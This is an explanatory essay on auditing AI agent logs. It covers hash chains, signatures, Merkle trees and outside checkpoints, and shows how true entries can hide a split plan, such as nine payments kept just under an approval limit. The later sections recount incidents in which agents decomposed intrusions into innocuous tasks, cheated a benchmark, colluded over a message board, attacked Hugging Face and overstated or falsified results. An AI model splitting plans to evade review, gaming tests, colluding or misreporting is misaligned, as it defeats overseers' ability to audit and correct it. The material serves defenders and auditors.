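# Accurate but misleading logs from AI agents that split harmful plans into innocuous steps

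## Agent logs and how tampering is made visible

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, editing files or making payments. The log of those actions is usually the main evidence of what the agent did, and engineers have good methods for detecting tampering. But a log can pass all of these checks, with every entry true, and still be misleading if the agent follows a *split plan*, which is a harmful plan divided into steps that each look innocuous on their own.

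### What a log entry holds

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. A program called the *harness* carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness normally writes the log too. Many models also work through a problem in text before they act. Only some logs keep this text, which is called the model's *visible reasoning* or chain of thought.

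A *session* is one run of an agent with its own context (the text the model can see). Anthropic wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", so long projects need files or notes to carry information between sessions. The *actor* is the person, account or agent that several sessions trace back to. An agent can also start a *subagent*, another agent that takes over part of the task, and logs easily omit such handovers. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not that a different agent had asked for it.

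A single log entry can be simple. The one below is based on a teaching example about a law firm's document agent in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), with a line added for the result.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Who | doc-agent, version 2.4.1, acting for the user alvarez |
| When | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC |
| Tool | send email |
| Arguments | the recipient's address and a fingerprint of the attachment |
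| Permission | grant g-5531 from the firm's authorization server |
| Result | the mail server accepted the message |

The fields recorded in a log determine which questions an auditor can answer later. If the harness leaves out an email's recipient, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the email went outside the firm, however many other entries there are. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately whether an action appears in the log at all and whether enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it. Their example is a database call whose entry lacks both the query and the returned data.

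The result field also needs careful reading, because it holds what the tool returned to the harness, which is usually but not always good evidence about the world. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

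### A chain of three entries

A *tamper-evident log* lets a reader detect later edits, deletions or reordering. Nearly all such logs use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash*. Anyone can compute a text's hash, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and that stored value is used in computing the entry's own hash.

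The open-source package *halo-record* has a typical recipe. It takes the record without its own hash, inserts the previous record's hash, puts the whole into a standard format so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and applies the common hash function SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it stores 64 zeros instead. Writing H for the hash function and e₁, e₂, e₃ for the contents of three entries, the chain is:

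h₁ = H(0, e₁)  h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)  h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Suppose the document agent reads a contract, emails it to a journalist and saves a summary. With invented four-character hashes, the log looks like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read contract.pdf | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | email contract.pdf to press@example.net | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | save summary.docx | b904 | 52da |

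If someone changes the recipient in entry 2 to the firm's own lawyer, a verifier that recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, e63f, which doesn't match the b904 stored there. The editor can replace b904 with e63f, but entry 3 still lists b904 as the hash of the entry before it. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a mismatch, because entry 3 still points to b904 and the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, recomputes the chain from its start and reports the first break as a wrong hash, a wrong predecessor or a gap in the numbering.

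The idea of linking records to make tampering visible comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They modeled their scheme on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A time-stamping service includes in each certificate a hash that depends on the certificates before it, so nobody can back-date a document without contradicting certificates that other customers already hold. They said the only remaining fraud was to make a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

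That fraud is much easier when one party holds the entire log. The calculation requires no secret, so whoever edits entry 2 can also recompute entry 3 and produce a valid chain. Cutting off the end is easier still. If somebody removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, as they did before the agent saved its summary. The paper on *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, states the general rule that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

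In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) deleted one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials, and the bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the chain, where no later record refers back to the deleted one. The detection rate therefore depends on the length of the test logs, which must have been short, perhaps eight or nine records. In a log of ten thousand entries, the chain would almost always reveal a random deletion, but someone with something to hide could choose to delete the last record, which the chain would miss.

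### Signatures, trees and outside checkpoints

A *digital signature* stops forgery by anyone who lacks the private signing key. The signer uses this key to compute the signature from the entry, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who can write to the log store but cannot reach the private key can no longer recompute the chain so that it passes this check. However, the agent's operator typically holds the key and can sign a false chain that passes.

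An intruder may also capture the key along with the machine. To address this, Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a logging machine that shares its starting secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, the logging machine replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key. Because the hash can't be reversed, an intruder who takes over at noon finds only the noon key and can't forge that morning's entries. In an earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, since the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants, and that cryptography can reveal deletions but not prevent them.

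Checking a long chain is slow, and *Merkle trees* remove most of the work. To build a tree from eight entries, the log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then a single one, the *root*. To prove that entry 5 belongs to the log, the keeper supplies the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. Anyone can recompute the root from these hashes and entry 5. A proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 27 for a log of 80 million. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of the larger size and got a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a plain hash chain might require 800 megabytes.

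Schneier and Kelsey trust the logging machine until somebody captures it, whereas Crosby and Wallach distrust the keeper of the log from the start. The keeper must be able to prove, on demand, that today's root and last week's root commit to the same entries up to last week. A keeper who has rolled the log back and started a different history cannot produce this proof. Neither can one who has created a *fork* by showing two readers different histories that share a beginning. Detection requires somebody to have kept last week's root and to ask for the proof, and Crosby and Wallach say that tampering cannot be detected in a log that nobody examines.

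An outside party therefore holds a *checkpoint*, a short summary of the log. In *halo-record*, it consists of two values, the number of records and the hash of the latest one, so the outside party, called a witness, never sees the contents. In the example above, the witness would store "3, 52da". If the operator cuts off entry 3, the log has two records and ends in b904. If the operator changes entry 2 and recomputes everything after it, the count is still right but the final hash differs from 52da. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an August 2026 article about the package, describes a vendor who deletes the records from one embarrassing Tuesday and seals the chain again. The file is internally consistent, and only a comparison with the witness's values exposes the deletion.

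The witness has to be somebody the reader has reason to trust, so one run by the vendor persuades only the vendor. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The newest entries have no outside protection until the next checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much recent history an intruder can remove unnoticed. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, the interval depends on the deployment, with a checkpoint after every privileged action where the risk is high, or once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

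According to the documentation of *halo-record*, a witness proves completeness. That claim is too strong if *completeness* has its ordinary audit meaning, which is that every relevant action has an entry. *Integrity* means that entries have not changed since they were written. A witness who holds the number 3 can tell that a third entry once existed, but cannot know about a fourth action that the harness never logged. Zhao distinguishes integrity from completeness, and tests completeness against a record that the agent does not write.

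### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these layers for agents that run for hours or days. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, which data the agent had drawn on, which code was loaded, and which other agent had asked for the action. The fields for data and the requesting agent supply *lineage*, a record of which earlier data and actions something came from. The recorder leaves out the model's visible reasoning because its form varies between providers, it raises privacy and property concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it.

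The recorder chains the events and groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It links each tree's root to the one before and posts the 32-byte result to a public blockchain. The blockchain serves the same purpose as the newspaper, so two firms in a dispute need not have agreed on a witness beforehand. At the assumed prices, posting the roots for 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, about 100 seconds of history are exposed to tampering at any moment.

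The test of the layers used a synthetic log of 10,000 events, tampered with at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of changes that the verifier detected.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

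The missing tenth is again the final entry. The trees cover it because each root fixes all the entries beneath it, including the last, but this helps only if the intruder cannot also replace the root. Without the anchor, a fork cannot be detected, because each branch is a valid chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an explicit non-goal. The recorder's guarantees cover only the events that reach it, so an action that bypasses it leaves no trace in the log. As future work, they suggest running the recording gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would make a bypass harder but not impossible. The recorder also doesn't guarantee the truth of what a compromised machine writes, and Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can log falsehoods under a seal that still verifies.

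Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They grade a log's integrity from 0 to 3: level 0 has no protection, level 1 is append-only, level 2 requires a hash chain, and level 3 requires signatures. The scale has no grade for an outside checkpoint, so an operator may still have shortened its own level 3 log.

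### Counting hits and false alarms

A split plan leaves the chain intact, so finding one is a matter of judging what the entries describe. This is the work of a *monitor*, a program, often itself an AI model, that scores agent activity for suspicion. Four measures say how well it does. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
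|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful, 80 of 179, or about 45%. *F1* combines precision and recall in one number:

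F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is about 0.57. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it doesn't count the harmless sessions that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

The 100% figures for Agent Flight Recorder are also recall figures, but for detecting changes to log entries. They don't measure detection of harmful plans in unchanged entries. In the same experiments, a plain text search for a particular policy check had a precision of only 0.013, because just one of its 79 matches was correct. A lookup by field in the structured log returned only the correct match.

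Precision also depends on how rare harmful sessions are. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions are harmful and the monitor keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, it catches 8 of them and flags about 100 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 7%, which means roughly thirteen of every fourteen alerts are false.

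## How true entries can mislead

Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints guard a log against changes after the harness writes it. But alteration is only one of four ways a log can mislead. The table illustrates all four with an agent that pays suppliers.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered entry | Someone changes a logged payment of 9,800 to 4,900 a week later | The hash chain, together with an outside checkpoint |
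| Missing entry | The agent makes a payment that the harness never logs | The bank's statement |
| False entry | The agent pays 9,800 and the harness logs 4,900 | The bank's statement |
| True entries that mislead together | The agent pays 9,800 as two payments of 4,900, and the harness logs both | Neither the chain nor the statement, which are both in order |

Checking a log against a bank statement can reveal a missing or false entry because the two don't match. When a large payment is split into two small ones, the log and the statement do match, since both show what happened. Financial auditors test separately for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (no events are missing), and Zhao applies both tests to agent logs. A log of the two payments of 4,900 passes both tests, and so can a log of any other split plan.

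### Nine payments of 4,900

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any payment above 5,000. In March 2026, the agent pays the same supplier 4,900 on nine working days, each time in a separate session.

| Session | Date | Log entry | Approval needed | Total so far (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Paid 4,900 to supplier S-17 | No | 4,900 |
| 2 | 3 March | Paid 4,900 to supplier S-17 | No | 9,800 |
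| 3 | 4 March | Paid 4,900 to supplier S-17 | No | 14,700 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 to 11 March | Five more payments of 4,900 to S-17 | No | 39,200 |
| 9 | 12 March | Paid 4,900 to supplier S-17 | No | 44,100 |

The log has a true entry for every payment. The chain verifies, and the log matches the witness's checkpoint. Each payment is 100 below the limit, so none breaks the approval rule as the company wrote it. But the payments total 44,100, almost nine times the limit, and no manager approved any of them.

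A reviewer who reads one session at a time will pass all nine. The total is easy to compute, but only for someone who sees the nine sessions together and thinks to add up the payments by supplier. A monthly report on payments above the limit would correctly show none.

The plan also doesn't have to appear in any single session. If the work is split across nine sessions, the agent in the ninth may have no information about the other eight. The plan could be in a notes file that the agent reads each morning, or it could be known only to the person who starts the sessions. AI control experiments, which assume that a model may work against its overseers, have studied harmful tasks spread over several steps.

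Suppose instead that the agent pays 4,900 to each of nine suppliers, all owned by one person. Adding up the payments by supplier no longer helps, because each supplier has received only 4,900. Adding them up by owner would still give 44,100, but no entry names an owner. The log is still a complete record of the agent's actions, but the shared ownership isn't one of those actions, so an auditor would have to look for it somewhere else, such as a company register.

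Both versions could also be innocent. A supplier might deliver paper every working day and bill for each delivery, and nine ordinary businesses might belong to the same holding company.

### Claims about purpose and claims about combined effect

A short proof by Zhao helps show which questions an auditor can settle from such a log. The auditor tests a claim with a decision rule, which takes the records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. A *world* is one possible history of the period the log covers, including the records it produces.

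Lemma 1 concerns two worlds that leave the same records. If a claim holds in one of these worlds and fails in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. To see why, write R(w) for the records that the rule reads in world w, and f for the rule:

R(w₁) = R(w₂), therefore f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))

The rule has the same input in the world where the claim is true and the world where it is false, so it gives the same verdict in both. The only verdict that avoids an error in both is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the claim is false and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true.

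Zhao applies the lemma to missing entries, since a log that omits an unauthorized email looks the same as the log of an agent that never sent one.

The same reasoning applies to a complete log, although Zhao doesn't take it that far. An agent could make the same nine payments to supplier S-17 in two different situations. In the first, the supplier delivered nine orders and the agent paid for each as it arrived. In the second, the company was buying one thing for 44,100, and the agent divided the price so that no manager would look at it. The action logs are identical because the actions are the same. The claim that the agent split the payments to avoid approval is false in the first case and true in the second, so no sound rule based only on the actions can decide it. A bank statement showing the same nine transfers doesn't help. Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about people, listing a user's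 intent among the things that can't be determined even from complete records.

Whether the agent paid supplier S-17 more than 5,000 in March without approval depends only on the payments and the approvals. If the records of both are true and complete, the auditor can find the answer by addition. In general, a claim is decidable when it has the same answer in every scenario that fits the records. Claims about total spending, the number of customer files an agent has copied, or the set of permissions it has collected are decidable. They are claims about *combined effect*, so they don't depend on the agent's reasons for acting.

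The table gives the verdicts that an auditor could reach from the payment log alone, assuming that the log is true and complete.

| Claim | Nine payments to one supplier | Nine suppliers with one owner |
|---|---|---|
| No payment was above 5,000 | Supported | Supported |
| Some supplier received more than 5,000 in total | Supported | Contradicted |
| Suppliers under one owner received more than 5,000 in total | Supported | Undecidable |
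| The agent split a purchase to avoid approval | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The two undecidable claims about the nine suppliers would take different evidence to settle. Ownership may be on record somewhere, and with a company register the auditor could tell whether the suppliers have one owner or nine. Settling the claim about purpose would take something like an instruction to keep every payment below 5,000. The agent's prompts or visible reasoning might let the auditor distinguish the innocent world from the planned one, in which case the lemma would no longer rule out a verdict. The auditor would still have to judge how far to trust that text.

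The lemma also sets a very strict standard, because a sound rule never makes a mistake. It rules out certainty about purpose, but an auditor who accepts some risk of error can still treat a suspicious pattern, such as nine payments that each fall 100 short of a limit, as probabilistic evidence of purpose.

Claims about combined effect are also hard to audit without a rule that covers that effect. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if somebody has fixed four things before the check: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the decision rule. The company in the example has a rule about single payments but none about totals. An auditor can report that 44,100 went to one supplier, but the agent broke no written rule by sending it. To make such a total a violation, the company would have to choose a limit, a period, and a way of grouping the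 payees. The new rule would also catch the honest paper supplier, which is tolerable if the payments then need a manager's signature, but much less so if they lead to an accusation of fraud.

Zhao's model assumes that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of the log but never record actions that didn't happen. If that holds and there are no refunds, actual spending is at least the total in the log. An incomplete log can therefore be enough to show that spending went over a limit, but showing that spending stayed under the limit requires proof that the log is complete.

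### True statements and false beliefs

Philosophers have long distinguished lying from misleading. In an example from Paul Grice, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the student is poor at philosophy, because a professor with anything better to report would have reported it. If the student is brilliant, the letter has misled the reader even though everything in it is true.

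Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, and deliberate misleading as saying something true in order to lead the audience into a false belief. In Saul's example, claiming to be an expert on statistics would be a lie, while claiming to have appeared on a United Nations statistics panel is true but may suggest the same expertise. Saul also points out that statistics can mislead without being false. The monthly report of zero payments above the limit is an example.

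Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is morally better than lying, but according to Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, all sides accept that there is a distinction. An auditor can find a lie by checking the statement against the facts, but this check can't find a false conclusion that a reader draws from a true statement. Checking each of the nine payment entries will never turn up an error, because the error is the belief that the company made nine small purchases.

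Experiments suggest that such beliefs are easy to produce. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working with the experimenters. The land was worth between $36 million and $44 million for housing, but more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and they asked whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially. All the buyers did. Some admitted it, some falsely said that they would build housing, and others avoided the question with true answers that began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

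| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price that sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| A true but misleading answer | 8% | $46.46 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

The small differences between the misleading answer and the lie were not statistically significant. The misled sellers also did not notice anything wrong. Until they learned of the buyer's real plan, they trusted the buyer about as much as the sellers who had heard the truth did.

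Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has since been accused of data fraud in other work. On *Living #49*, the Many Co-Authors page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors said she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know. The experiment was also small, and its sellers had only a conversation to go on. An auditor who compares the records of nine sessions is in a better position.

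Rogers and colleagues contrast paltering, which is misleading with true statements, with lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent, and lying by commission, where the deceiver states something false. Paltering corresponds fairly well to the log of a split plan, lying by omission to missing entries, and lying by commission to false ones. The match is imperfect because a palterer chooses what to say, whereas a harness records each payment mechanically. *When intents to educate can misinform* describes *inadvertent* paltering, in which speakers neither want to deceive nor realize that their true statements are misleading. A log can also mislead without anyone intending it. In a split plan, however, whoever decides to make nine payments instead of one also decides, before anything is logged, what the log will contain.

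Better protection of records may even encourage this sort of choice. *Promoting Less Complex and More Honest Price Negotiations* (Engelmann, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a market game in which people bargained over used cars, some with access to authenticated car histories. Communication became more honest overall, but some of the remaining dishonesty shifted to evasion. The traders were people in a laboratory, so the result is only a hint about agents. Still, a tamper-evident log has a similar effect on incentives, because it makes changing the record riskier without limiting the agent's choice of actions.

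### Testimony, half-truths and cash deposits

Courts and legislators have had to decide how to treat people who mislead others with true statements. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a true but misleading answer could be perjury. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, had testified under oath about the assets of his company, which had sought an arrangement with its creditors. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered, also truthfully, that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. He did not mention the personal account he had kept in Geneva for nearly five years, on which he had drawn checks for more than $180,000.

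The Court unanimously reversed Bronston's conviction. The perjury statute covers statements that a witness believes to be false, and the Court declined to extend it to true statements with false implications. The Court thought the lawyer should have noticed that the answer didn't fit the question and asked another. An auditor can likewise ask a further question when a true answer isn't useful. No payment in the nine-payment log was above the limit, but an auditor who also asks how much each supplier received in March will find the 44,100 total.

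The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. In a footnote, the Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. By that reasoning, 4,900 is a false answer to the question of how much the supplier received, even though it is a true entry for each of the nine payments.

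The comparison with testimony has a limit. Lawyers largely control what a witness discloses, so the law can rely on them to press for more. The Court noted that the law of fraud goes further in punishing false impressions made from true statements, because the deceiver "selects and arranges the representations". A split plan resembles fraud in this respect, because the person or agent behind it chooses the actions, and through them the entries. The auditor usually arrives too late to ask for fields that the harness didn't record.

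US securities law applies a stricter standard of this kind. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids companies to leave out important facts if the omission makes their statements misleading. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned storage terminals for liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. Its share price fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined.

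The Court distinguished a *half-truth*, which is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification, from a *pure omission*, where the company says nothing. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it has made a pure omission, while a child who tells the parents about having had dessert has told a half-truth. Only half-truths violate the rule. Quoting an earlier case, the Court said that for half-truths "literal accuracy is not enough". It did not decide exactly when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth.

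A manager who reports that every payment in March was within the limit, but leaves out the total, is telling a half-truth, a true statement that omits a critical qualification. The log is harder to classify. When all nine payments go to one supplier, the log contains everything a reader needs to correct the false impression, although the information is spread over nine sessions. When the payments go to different suppliers with the same owner, the log does omit the critical qualification, but the harness never had that information. The half-truth standard therefore fits the summaries that people write from logs better than the logs themselves. It suggests that anyone who certifies an agent's spending should have to include the totals.

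The closest legal parallel to the nine payments comes from US rules on reporting cash, where the transactions themselves create the false impression. Financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Aggregation*, a section of the federal regulations in the eCFR, treats several transactions as one if the institution knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches are counted together. The rule tests the combined effect of the transactions, whatever the customer's reasons for them.

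Adding up transactions works only if someone has information about all of them. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau responsible for these reports, received a question about a customer who paid cash for a money transfer at one outlet, then took $7,000 to another on the same day to send to the same recipient. Neither outlet knew about the other transaction, but the licensed company behind them knew about both. Similarly, each session of a purchasing agent may have no information about the others, while the operator holds the logs of them all.

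A separate U.S. statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. A shopkeeper who deposits the day's takings of $9,000 on nine evenings can leave the same bank records as a criminal who splits $81,000 into nine deposits to evade the requirements, but only the criminal has broken this law. To prove the offense, a prosecutor needs evidence beyond the deposits or has to persuade a jury that an innocent explanation is too unlikely.

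A clerk or a program can compute the daily total, and it leads only to a report, not an accusation. But it would miss both series of $9,000 deposits, since no single day reaches $10,000. The structuring offense covers deposits spread over any number of days, but it requires proof of what the depositor intended. The company with the purchasing agent faces the same trade-off. A daily limit of 5,000 per supplier would miss all nine payments, because each falls on a different day, while the same limit applied monthly would stop the second payment. Limits over longer periods catch slower plans, but they also send more of the company's ordinary purchases to a manager.

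## Two investigations that had to join many sessions

The nine payments are an invented example. In two real cases, one in 2025 and one in 2026, investigators had to combine records from many agent sessions to work out what had happened. These cases show how much work that takes and what investigators get wrong when some sessions are missing. Neither is an exact example of one agent hiding its own plan behind true log entries. In the 2025 case, people made the plan and gave the agent pieces of it. In the 2026 case, agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some falsified parts of their records.

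### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

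The operators had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They told the agent that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defenses. The framework held the overall plan outside the agent, tracked each attack's progress, and combined the results of many sessions. Someone reading a single session might have seen only a security tester's routine request, with a plausible explanation.

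Some sessions must have contained more than that. The agent also kept running notes on the passwords and data it had collected, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to colleagues. An investigator with those notes could have read about much of the campaign in one place, though Anthropic doesn't say whether its investigators used them.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The estimate comes from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, thousands of requests arrived at several per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. The agent also read far more data than it wrote as text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. This evidence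 comes from the traffic as a whole, so no single request would have shown it.

It is less clear what the 80 to 90% measures. In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operators spent 2 to 20 minutes on stages that took the agent one to six hours. That is around 4 or 5% of the time, well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and used Claude to analyze the large amount of data. It says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't say what evidence linked the accounts or sessions, or how many innocent customers showed similar patterns. The case is therefore evidence that joining sessions worked once, but it provides no recall or false-positive rate for the method.

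Anthropic also found that the agent often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. A count of break-ins based on the agent's own reports would probably have been too high. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board on a shared server for software packages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models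 and datasets.

Hugging Face at first had only its own records of the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company says that it detected the intrusion when its monitoring system correlated several signals. It then ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, map the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. When it published the disclosure, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it.

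Hugging Face followed up with a longer timeline, whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face took these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. It had retrieved some of the agents' logs while fighting off the intrusion. Without them, it would have had only its platform logs to work from.

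The timeline refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular. Hugging Face had noticed a swarm of short-lived machines, but hundreds of agents working through a shared base can look like one intruder to the target. The count of 700 came later, from OpenAI's records.

OpenAI had those records from the start, but it didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. On 19 July, an alert about its own systems led its staff to the ExploitGym agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. These shared details made it likely that the companies were investigating the same incident.

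OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. An internal team observed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After agents took over the package server and caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages. By then the company had accurate records of the behavior from several dates, so it failed more in interpreting and communicating the evidence than in logging it.

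### Tracing assignments from agent to agent

OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and visible reasoning. The investigators took messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written and read them, which let them trace a chain from one session to the next.

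The investigators found a coordinator this way. The agent that started the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], that had the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When the investigators drew 30 transcripts at random, 9 of the agents had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

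Someone reading one of those nine transcripts would see an agent accept a request from another agent with a strange name. The request might have passed through several other agents first, and only their transcripts connect it to its source. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The share also measures influence over the cheating effort in general. During the attack on Hugging Face, PHASEONE[big] gave some orders, but other agents did most of the coordinating.

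Joining the records also helped explain sessions that made little sense alone. One transcript ends abruptly. Messages on the board show that another agent had urged this one to try something that might crash it permanently, and it had agreed to try and report back. When no report came, the others warned each other not to repeat the test. Elsewhere, agents agreed to risk their own tasks, or to finish early, so that those still running could learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Reviewed one at a time, these sessions would look like crashes and failed attempts.

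The board also shows how quickly the agents joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon took part. Many had been working on other projects until one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems.

### What the first 285 transcripts left out

Before the investigators had the 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI gave them about 80 and then some 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six, so most of the sessions behind the attack were evidently still missing.

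For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from the relevant week that mentioned the main message board. METR repeated the test with 100 new messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, which left one unexplained.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
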